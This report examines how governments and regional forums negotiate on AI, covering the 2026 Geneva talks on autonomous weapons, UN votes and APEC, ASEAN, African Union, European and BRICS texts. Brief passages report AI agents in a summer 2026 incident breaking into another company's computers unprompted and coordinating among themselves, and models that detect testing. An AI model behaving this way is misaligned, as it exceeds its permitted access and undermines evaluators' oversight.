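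The panel's options, the September call and the Paris Call match most closely on sharing incident reports, which all three include. António Guterres welcomed the September call and the panel's brief on the same day, according to dpa-AFX.

Governments trust testing more than the experts do. Both calls rely heavily on independent evaluation, even though some models can detect when they are being tested. The September call's demand for sufficient access could help if it lets evaluators examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

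Neither call mentions the experts' concern about agents acting together. During the summer's incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

The two calls also don't address how companies train AI, which the panel thinks may be leading agents to adopt goals of their own. Governments can require tests and incident reports without knowing why an agent misbehaves, but to regulate training they would need to know which methods cause the problem, and the experts can't yet tell them.

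## What have conferences on autonomous weapons agreed?

Governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, nine years before the Bletchley summit. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have since agreed on a working description of these weapons and on the need for human judgement when armies use them. They still disagree about whether the world needs new law. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

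### The convention and its expert group

The convention's detailed rules are in separate protocols, and each of its 128 parties must join at least two of its choice. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a review conference from mandating negotiations on a new protocol.

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to hold informal meetings of experts. Three meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group is open to every party, and its members negotiate for their governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and campaign groups also attend.

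At the next review conference, in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) says Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks. Two years later the parties gave the group a more specific job, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but they did not decide the instrument's legal form.

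The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

The last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. The text was still unfinished that evening, so in den Bosch announced that the group would "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on its last day. Delegates adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday, though he later gave the adoption date as Friday.

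He presented the result to the parties a week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript with no official standing. The agreed elements are:

- a description, or "characterization", of lethal autonomous weapons systems
- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, applies to them, with related prohibitions
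- a requirement of control and human judgement, to make sure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts took years to agree on a description of an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 version of its *Rolling Text* (2025) describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Setting the target's parameters in advance does not count as intervention.

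Before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch stated his understanding of it in a session that the United Nations also transcribed. He understood the description to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on the system's intended purpose. By that reading, a drone whose operator normally approves every strike is still an autonomous weapon if it can also strike without approval.

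He also explained what counts as people choosing a target themselves. If soldiers pick out three trucks and send a drone to destroy them, the description probably doesn't apply, because the soldiers chose the targets. If they instead tell the drone to attack any military truck in a valley, the description applies, because the drone chooses which trucks to hit.

The final text disappointed campaigners. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the most fundamental changes "at last minute".

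Some changes were small but important. An earlier draft would have ensured that people understood a weapon's effects, but in den Bosch said this was difficult and changed the wording to ensure only that the effects *can be* understood. A manufacturer might satisfy the new wording with a clear manual, even if the officer using the weapon had never read it.

The elements also do not ban autonomous weapons that target people. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36, noted the same gap in the 2025 draft. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked for such a ban and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The rule would allow an attack on a tank but not on a school that soldiers were using as a base, because a machine may not be able to tell when the soldiers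 have left.

### "Shall", "should" or nothing

One example of consensus drafting is a paragraph on manufacturing and other subjects, which in den Bosch deleted on the Thursday of the last week after it had gone through many versions. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall", because treaties use that word, but that "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

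At Bletchley, governments had solved a similar problem by changing "must" to "should". This was easier because there was no existing legal duty that the change could weaken. The delegates in Geneva were restating parts of the law of war, where a softer verb could suggest that an existing rule was optional. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the rest, and Brazil hoped that future talks would return to the subject.

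Elsewhere the group used "must", and Türkiye agreed only after putting its own interpretation on the record. Its delegate said that each "must" reflected existing obligations and applied to a state only as far as it already had them. She added that Türkiye was not accepting these rules as customary law, which binds states through general practice even if they have signed no treaty.

Her reservation helps to explain why a state would block a protocol, even before negotiations start, when it could decline to join. If many states write down a rule and follow it, lawyers may eventually argue that it binds everyone. A treaty can also make a weapon disreputable, as the 1997 ban did for landmines, and this may make the weapon harder to buy or use even for states that never signed.

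### Who has to control what?

Delegates who agreed to the same paragraphs on human control gave very different accounts of what they require.

| Speaker | Human control | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, under common rules | Yes, as soon as possible |
| Russia | Necessary, but each state should decide its form and method | No convincing case |
| Türkiye | No new legal standard, and no constant direct control at every phase | No |
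| United States | Control and human judgement help to uphold existing law | Prefers national guidelines |
| ICRC | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest | Yes |

Russia and Austria disagree about who decides whether there is enough human control. Under Russia's position, if a Russian commander launched a swarm of drones and let them choose targets for six hours, Russia could say that the launch order was enough control. Austria wants to avoid what its delegate called "a myriad of national approaches". The agreed elements describe how people can exercise control, but not who decides whether it is enough. Italy's delegate said that control can be direct or indirect.

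The wording on human control has also changed. Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". The 2025 draft referred to "appropriate human judgement and control", as Article 36 noted. American and Turkish delegates quoted the 2026 version as "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch still summarises it as human control and judgement, and France's delegate said it reaffirmed that people control these systems. A government that wanted more freedom could argue that software limits on where and when a weapon operates count as control.

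That may have been deliberate. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. The American delegate later called these paragraphs "critical advances in our collective thinking".

All of this concerns a commander's authority over an attack, which is a narrower subject than the loss of control that worries experts on general-purpose AI. The two subjects overlap when a weapon can change the parameters of its own mission. France wanted more work on limiting that ability, but the group did not agree on any limits.

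In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The United States had agreed with China a year earlier that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It therefore probably objected to something else in the resolution, perhaps the reference to totally eliminating nuclear weapons.

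### Are autonomous weapons already in use?

The elements describe what would make a weapon autonomous, but they don't identify which armies have such weapons. The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, and no organization has produced an equivalent for autonomous weapons. The UN's scientific panel could not produce one because its mandate excludes military AI.

Other accounts differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the weapons as "already a reality" and their use as widespread. Activists quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. Reports of concern about these weapons most often mention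 Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

These accounts may partly reflect different definitions. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, which can include older weapons without AI, while the activists were talking about drones.

Public information also does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular strike, as Anews points out. Wreckage may show that a drone could choose a target, but not whether an operator approved the shot. The group's description avoids some of this difficulty because an inspector could test what a weapon can do. A rule requiring human judgement in each attack would be harder to check. Traceability would have helped, but HRW lists it among the cuts.

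### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

Well over 90 of the convention's 128 parties must have voted in favour, because only 30 of the UN's 193 members did not.

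The previous year's resolution was weaker. In it, the UN General Assembly asked the parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and 156 states supported it in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. Support grew as the wording became stronger, unlike at the AI summits, where weaker statements had more signatories.

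One reason may be that a yes vote in New York commits a state to little. The resolution is a recommendation, and the "instrument" it calls for need not be a treaty. In Geneva, fewer states had wanted to move to negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. That was still many more than the 42 that had said a year earlier they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

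### The review conference of November 2026

By September, governments had set out what they wanted from the review conference. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate. Austria's delegate said more deliberation would not resolve anything. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to have enough time to do so. Russia said the group should remain "a forum for discussions". The American delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

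France was between these positions. It preferred a mandate to negotiate but would accept whatever could win consensus. Panama took a harder line, proposing that the group meet for at most five days if it got no mandate to negotiate.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed beginning negotiations. When the conference opened on 16 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, sent a video message urging it to move towards a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

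Several formal meetings during the week were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict.

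The convention had also lost time in 2025, when its annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and delegates skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will.

The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but they did not agree until after four the next morning. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, relaying a report by the French-language Swiss broadcaster RTS, uses "develop" instead of "elaborate", which is probably a difference in translation.

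The change in the mandate on autonomous weapons matters less than it seems. In 2019 Russia proposed that the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The Assembly did so, and the result was a binding treaty.

| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures |
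| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, whatever its legal form |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form |

The parties had already used "elaborate" in 2021, but for "possible measures" rather than an instrument. The change is progress, though slow. The greater weakness of the 2026 mandate is that it leaves the instrument's legal form open. The group will recommend one, but if it keeps working by consensus, a single state could still block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

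The outcome is closer to what the United States and India asked for in September than to the seven countries' proposal. It gives the group two years, and the American delegate had already talked about what it would take "to develop an instrument". But Russia and Türkiye also made a concession, because the mandate now allows a binding instrument as one possible result. Russia had wanted only a discussion forum, and Türkiye had said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

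### Was consensus worth it?

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could also take a negative view of it. Guterres had wanted states to negotiate, and even conclude, a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the path to one was "still open". Thöni called the mandate a concrete result that would help states decide which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate.

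The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complains that states have found it enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who had supported the stronger proposal, was also frustrated and said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

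The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the military powers in the talks. Japan, South Korea and India made this point in September. So did South Africa, which wanted negotiations but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. The September text supports their argument, because the United States and Russia both accepted its description of autonomous weapons and its requirement for human judgement. A month later in New York, where they had no veto, both voted against the resolution and made no commitment.

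But keeping them in the talks meant accepting changes to the text that most delegations didn't want, and Russia accepted human control on terms that let each state define it. A government's agreement is worth little if its army can comply without changing anything. The agreed text may be most useful to other states, which could use its shared description of these weapons in a treaty of their own.

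The convention offers the majority one other way forward, which Panama mentioned in September. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Seventy parties favoured negotiations, more than the 65 needed. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so a majority could start negotiations on its own but probably not finish them.

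After the conference, the ICRC told states that they "must find a way" to deliver what 163 of them had called for, without saying they had to do so through the convention. Human Rights Watch had already argued in 2021 for an independent process, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join such a treaty, but it could still do some good without them, as the landmine treaty has.

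### Conferences outside the convention

States that want a treaty have also met without the states that oppose one. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean countries, which ended with the Belén Communiqué. Members of the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago in September 2023, and West African states adopted a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. All three texts call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

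These meetings reached agreement easily because the participants already agreed on the main question. None of the meetings could bind a major arms producer, but they helped smaller states arrive in Geneva and New York with a common position, which may be one reason for the large majorities in the General Assembly.

Austria invited everyone to a conference in Vienna at the end of April 2024, and more than 140 states took part. The conference ended with a chair's summary that calls for urgent work towards a legal instrument. Austria was later one of the seven countries behind the proposal of November 2026.

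The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which cover autonomous weapons and other military AI, such as systems that help commanders make plans or sort intelligence.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
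| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

In The Hague, governments agreed that military AI should comply with international law and that people must remain responsible for decisions. In Seoul, they added that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principles from A Coruña affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage testing, clear chains of command, and training for operators. None of these texts is binding, and none bans a weapon.

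Endorsements fell as the texts became more detailed, possibly because detail puts governments off. The American government also changed between Seoul and A Coruña, which may explain part of the fall. But the new administration endorsed the much vaguer New Delhi Declaration later in the same month as the A Coruña conference, so the wording may have mattered to it as well.

The General Assembly also voted in 2025, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, the subject of these summits. The five votes against included those of the United States, Russia and Israel, the three countries that opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons a year later.

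## How do regional forums form their positions on AI?

Most regional forums prepare statements on AI much as they prepare statements on trade or fisheries. The country chairing the forum picks a theme, officials negotiate for months, and ministers or leaders approve a text at a meeting that covers many other subjects. Caribbean and West African states used regional meetings to agree on a common position on autonomous weapons. Regional texts on civilian AI are mostly about gaining access to the technology and profiting from it, and they rarely mention loss of control.

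### APEC: from Gyeongju to Chengdu

APEC's members call themselves economies because Taiwan and Hong Kong take part alongside China. According to EyeShenzhen, a website about the host city of the 2026 summit, APEC works on five levels: leaders, ministers, senior officials, committees and working groups, and the secretariat. The chair changes every year, passing from South Korea in 2025 to China in 2026 and Vietnam in 2027.

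APEC leaders agreed their main text on AI in Gyeongju, a year before the Shenzhen meeting. The text, an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 (APEC, 2025), opens with AI's promise for innovation, productivity and growth. *Asia Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says AI regulation was not mentioned at the Gyeongju meeting.

China then hosted two AI meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Digital ministers met on 23 July under China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, and issued the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026). CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* lists the dangers the ministers agreed to work on: data breaches, online fraud, weak supply chains, threats to privacy and risks to children online.

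The next day APEC, a wider forum, produced its *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). The statement uses the verb "encourage" seven times. Its firmest promise is that the member economies are "committed to organizing policy dialogues on AI" at meetings of APEC's digital economy group. The members can keep this promise just by holding the meetings.

The statement asks for "secure" AI but never uses the words "safe" or "safety". Zhuang Rongwen, China's internet regulator, had opened the forum by calling for AI that is open, safe and people-centred, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). The New Delhi declaration, written five months earlier, also used "secure" instead of "safe". The difference may matter less to the Chinese hosts than to others, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

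Other phrases look like a compromise between the two largest members, the United States and China. Members praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", which suits the United States, and encouraged support for open-source models, which President Xi Jinping had asked for in Gyeongju. Neither of APEC's accounts shows who proposed which phrase.

### APEC: four days in Shenzhen

The leaders' text was still unfinished when summit week began. On Monday 16 November, senior officials discussed a Chinese proposal for a separate statement on AI, the digital economy and human well-being. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026), the proposal called for wider use of AI and for action against the risks of unsafe development.

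On Tuesday the officials' chair, Chen Xu, told reporters that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. He was more guarded in remarks carried by 聯合新聞網, saying that the economies had common expectations of AI but might take different paths.

China had hoped to settle the APEC text that evening. Members of Taiwan's delegation told 聯合新聞網 that a day later many economies still disagreed with parts of it, mainly over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI". They warned against seeing this as simply a fight between China and the United States, and said that APEC texts can remain unsettled until the last moment in any year.

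At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump suggested renaming AI "SI", short for "super intelligence", because "artificial" can make the technology sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If governments called every chatbot "super intelligence", they would need another term for AI far beyond human ability, which many researchers think would be the hardest kind to control.

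The leaders adopted their text, the Shenzhen Outlook, on Thursday 19 November. The term "AI" remained in it, at least in the name of the 2025 initiative and in a sentence on malicious use.

### What the Outlook says about AI

The Outlook has 23 points, according to ABC Color. The leaders used more supportive language for other subjects than for AI. They welcomed a new framework for digital trade and approved a ten-year plan for transport and other links between their economies. They only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions on AI governance, such as the AI Initiative they had adopted a year earlier.

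The technological dangers they named are data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of AI and other new technologies. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports the last as the misuse of digital technologies in general. In each case the wrongdoer is a person, so none of them covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer.

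On the day the leaders adopted the text, Trump told them that the technology had "some bad elements" which people must manage carefully, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The Outlook contains no commitment that conflicts with either remark. A stronger passage on governance would have needed his agreement, so his position probably limited what China could get. The Taiwanese delegates' warning suggests, however, that he was not the only obstacle.

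The leaders also endorsed a separate statement on technology and jobs. Its Chinese title refers to "emerging technologies", employment and prosperity. Profile (2026), a Russian magazine, describes the version on the Kremlin's website as being about using AI, digital and new technologies for jobs and well-being. This may be the final form of the statement that China proposed on Monday. If so, the term "emerging technologies" was convenient, because negotiators could not agree whether to write "AI" or "SI". Profile's account of the final texts includes no warning about unsafe development.

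### Why "Outlook"?

APEC leaders usually issue a declaration, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that China, as host of the 2026 Shenzhen meeting, had decided to change the document's name. UDN's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 會議提出「深圳展望」* (2026) adds that members disagreed about the change. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, still wrote in *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) that the meeting had adopted a "Leaders' Declaration", and APEC's website listed the text among its declarations.

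Calling the text an outlook rather than a declaration makes no legal difference, because neither binds APEC members. "Outlook" sounds more like a description of the future than a promise, which may have reassured reluctant members. China may also have wanted a title that set its year as host apart. Agreeing on a joint text was something of an achievement, since the leaders failed to issue one in 2018 and settled for a reduced version in 2025.

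Chinese accounts gave the Shenzhen Outlook greater importance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026). City News Service wrote that it set a four-year roadmap for AI governance, among other things. But the leaders were praising work on an initiative they had already agreed, which runs to 2030, so this was hardly a new roadmap.

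### ASEAN: autonomy as a choice for companies

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also decides by consensus, as its charter requires. Its digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025. Both are voluntary and contain advice for companies as well as governments.

Singapore had the most influence on the content of the ASEAN guides on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists two Singaporean frameworks, one on AI in general and one on generative AI, and each ASEAN guide closely follows one of them. A region can therefore have a common position because one member already had a text and the others were content to adapt it.

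The 2024 guide deals with autonomy more directly than anything from APEC. It describes three degrees of human involvement. A person can make each decision with AI's advice, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to act alone. The guide recommends that companies choose based on how likely and how severe a mistake would be. A shop could let AI recommend shoes without supervision, while a hospital would want a doctor to decide on treatment.

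This treats autonomy as something a company grants. It gives little help with a system that acts more autonomously than the company intended, a risk that worried the UN's scientific panel in 2026. The expanded guide lists six risks, including false answers, deepfakes, bias and leaks of private information, but doesn't list this one.

ASEAN leaders backed a regional AI safety network in October 2025, when Malaysia chaired the group. The network could let countries without an AI safety institute draw on the expertise of those that have one, such as Singapore. This is a practical way to address a shortage of testers, provided that the network gets staff and access to models.

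### Shanghai and the proposed cooperation body

The World AI Conference takes place in Shanghai every July. Chinese ministries and the city government organise it, and foreign officials, scientists and companies attend. China can publish its own proposals there without negotiating each line with its guests, so those proposals are a better guide to China's position than to the region's.

In July 2025 China used the conference to publish a Global AI Governance Action Plan and to propose a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi (2025) took the proposal to the APEC leaders that November in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*. He said the organisation would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Chinese state media have named Shanghai as its possible headquarters, according to TechInformed.

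Xi himself addressed the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He offered to help developing countries develop AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Access to AI is also a source of tension between China and the United States. On the Monday of the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

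China writes about loss of control mainly in its domestic texts. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say the Chinese government has guidelines for trustworthy AI that are meant to address the danger of AI escaping control. The texts they consider relevant include China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025.

Their own report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, another international forum based in China, and shows how such forums can combine foreign participation with Chinese drafting. One of the two leaders works at Cambridge, and the contributors include people from universities in Southampton, Münster and Moscow. But every organisation in the writing group is Chinese or based in China. The group proposes a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls, as the Chinese government does.

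### Africa: a strategy and a summit

The commission of the African Union, which has 55 member states, prepared a Continental AI Strategy with the help of experts and consultations. Ministers responsible for digital technology endorsed it in June 2024, and the union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, adopted it in Accra in July. The council tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single government cannot block a text, whereas at APEC it can.

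Four of the strategy's five aims are about gaining more from AI through wider use, better infrastructure and skills, cooperation, and investment. The other is to reduce AI's risks, mainly harm to people who had no part in building the systems: bias against Africans who are missing from the training data, lost jobs, disinformation, and damage to African cultures and languages.

Rwanda convened the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025 with the World Economic Forum. About 50 African governments endorsed its Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Rwanda asked governments to join a text, as hosts of AI summits do, instead of putting it through a permanent council, as the African Union does. The declaration's best-known plan is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The declaration also provides for an Africa AI Council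 to coordinate the work.

A sum of money makes the Kigali text more specific than most declarations, but no government promised a fixed share of it.

### Latin America: ethics through UNESCO

Chile, with UNESCO (the UN's organisation for education, science and culture) and the regional development bank CAF, convened ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean for a summit on AI in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Uruguay hosted the second summit in Montevideo in October 2024. Between the two summits, Colombia held a ministerial meeting in Cartagena, which produced a separate declaration. Each government chooses whether to support the texts from these meetings, which are not binding.

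UNESCO's part in organising the summits affected their content. The Santiago declaration builds on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. The ministers therefore started from wording their governments had already accepted, including principles such as fairness, gender equality, privacy and sustainability. They also wanted AI to reflect the region's cultures and to give its countries a say in how others govern the technology.

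Ministers meeting in Santiago planned a regional council on AI, and in Montevideo they agreed on a roadmap for 2024 and 2025. A roadmap with dates is useful because outsiders can check later what happened to each item.

The 2021 recommendation's principle on autonomy is that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Like ASEAN's guide, it concerns the decisions people choose to hand over.

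### Europe: what did a binding treaty cost?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these texts. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are the organisation's usual concerns. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it from 2022 in a Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The EU and 11 non-member states, including Canada, Japan and the United States, also took part. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

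States that join must make sure that public authorities using AI respect human rights, assess the risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Negotiators made four concessions on what the treaty covers:

- **Companies.** A state can apply the treaty's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. It has to declare which it has chosen.
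- **National security.** States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law.
- **Defence.** The treaty does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research.** It generally leaves out AI systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

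The concession on companies was the most disputed. The United States wanted to limit the treaty's direct duties to public bodies, while the EU wanted companies included. The compromise lets both sides join, but its effects differ between countries. If a company uses AI to reject job applicants in a country that has applied the treaty to companies, the applicants can rely on the treaty's principles. In a country that has declared a voluntary code to be an appropriate measure, applicants may gain very little.

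Before the final round, campaign groups argued that a human-rights treaty should not treat companies and security agencies so leniently. The argument for the compromise is that it kept the United States, whose companies lead the field, in the negotiations, and the United States did sign the treaty in Vilnius. The strength of that argument depends on whether the United States ever ratifies the treaty, since a signature alone places no new obligations on its companies.

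The research exception would matter most after an incident like the one in summer 2026, which began during OpenAI's own tests. A government could argue that the treaty did not apply, and a critic could reply that breaking into another company's computers shows that testing can affect people's rights.

The treaty's definition of AI notes that systems differ in their autonomy, but the later articles make no use of this distinction. The "individual autonomy" that the treaty protects is people's freedom to decide for themselves. The treaty does not mention loss of control, although it requires oversight suited to the context and asks each state to consider a moratorium or ban on uses that the state finds incompatible with human rights.

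Most regional forums don't mention loss of control, and the EU is the clearest exception. The preamble to its AI Act repeats the Bletchley phrase about issues of control and mentions models that copy themselves. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The EU has staff to enforce these rules and can fine companies, so it has more use for a precise list of dangers than a forum that only exchanges advice.

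### BRICS

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has admitted other members, including Egypt, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The country that chairs the group organises its work for the year, the leaders' representatives negotiate the text, and the leaders adopt it by consensus.

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at its centre and stressed national sovereignty, open-source cooperation and the needs of developing countries. They discussed mitigating risks in general terms. At the bloc's 2026 summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for members, according to The Daily Jagran. The platform could reduce members' dependence on expensive Western systems, though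 they might depend on Chinese ones instead.

### Who mentions loss of control?

| Forum | Who leads the drafting | How members agree | Closest approach to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | The yearly host and senior officials | Consensus | Malicious use of AI by people |
| ASEAN | Digital officials, with strong influence from Singapore | Consensus | How far a person should supervise a system |
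| World AI Conference | The Chinese government | None needed for China's own proposals | Named in China's domestic safety texts |
| African Union | The union's commission | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority | General risks to people and societies |
| Latin American summits | The host, with UNESCO and CAF | Each government chooses | Ethical principles on human responsibility |
| Council of Europe | A committee of states | Negotiation, then ratification by each state | Oversight, and a duty to consider bans |
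| BRICS | The yearly chair | Consensus | Risks in general |

Governments might leave out loss of control because they disagree about it, because they care more about other things, or because they can't assess the most advanced models. In their preface, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh attribute the difficulty of cooperating to differences in development, capacity and priorities, which supports all three explanations.

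APEC's members disagree less about the risk of losing control of AI than their quarrels in Shenzhen suggest. Eleven of the 21 endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024, including its warning about systems that evade human oversight. China did not, but it accepted milder wording on control at Bletchley and writes about the danger in domestic documents. So the United States and China, the two most powerful members, have each acknowledged some version of the risk. They disagree about who may regulate AI and even what to call it, and that dispute can keep a shared concern out of a joint statement just as a dispute about the risk could.

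The evidence for other priorities is stronger, because the same government endorses different things in different places. Chile hosted the Santiago meeting in October 2023 and about a week later endorsed the Bletchley text's warning of "catastrophic harm". Rwanda endorsed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts, then hosted a summit in Kigali that was mostly about investment. As far as anyone knows, neither government changed its mind about frontier AI between meetings; they went to one to discuss its dangers and to another to discuss their own economies. Participants at the Chengdu forum explicitly told APEC that the next challenge was to turn AI into practical benefits, not to build more powerful models.

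These priorities are reasonable for a country that builds no frontier AI, because its ministers can improve schools and power supplies but have little influence over a laboratory in California. The weakness of this argument is that an uncontrolled AI agent could cross borders and enter the computer systems of the country's hospitals and banks.

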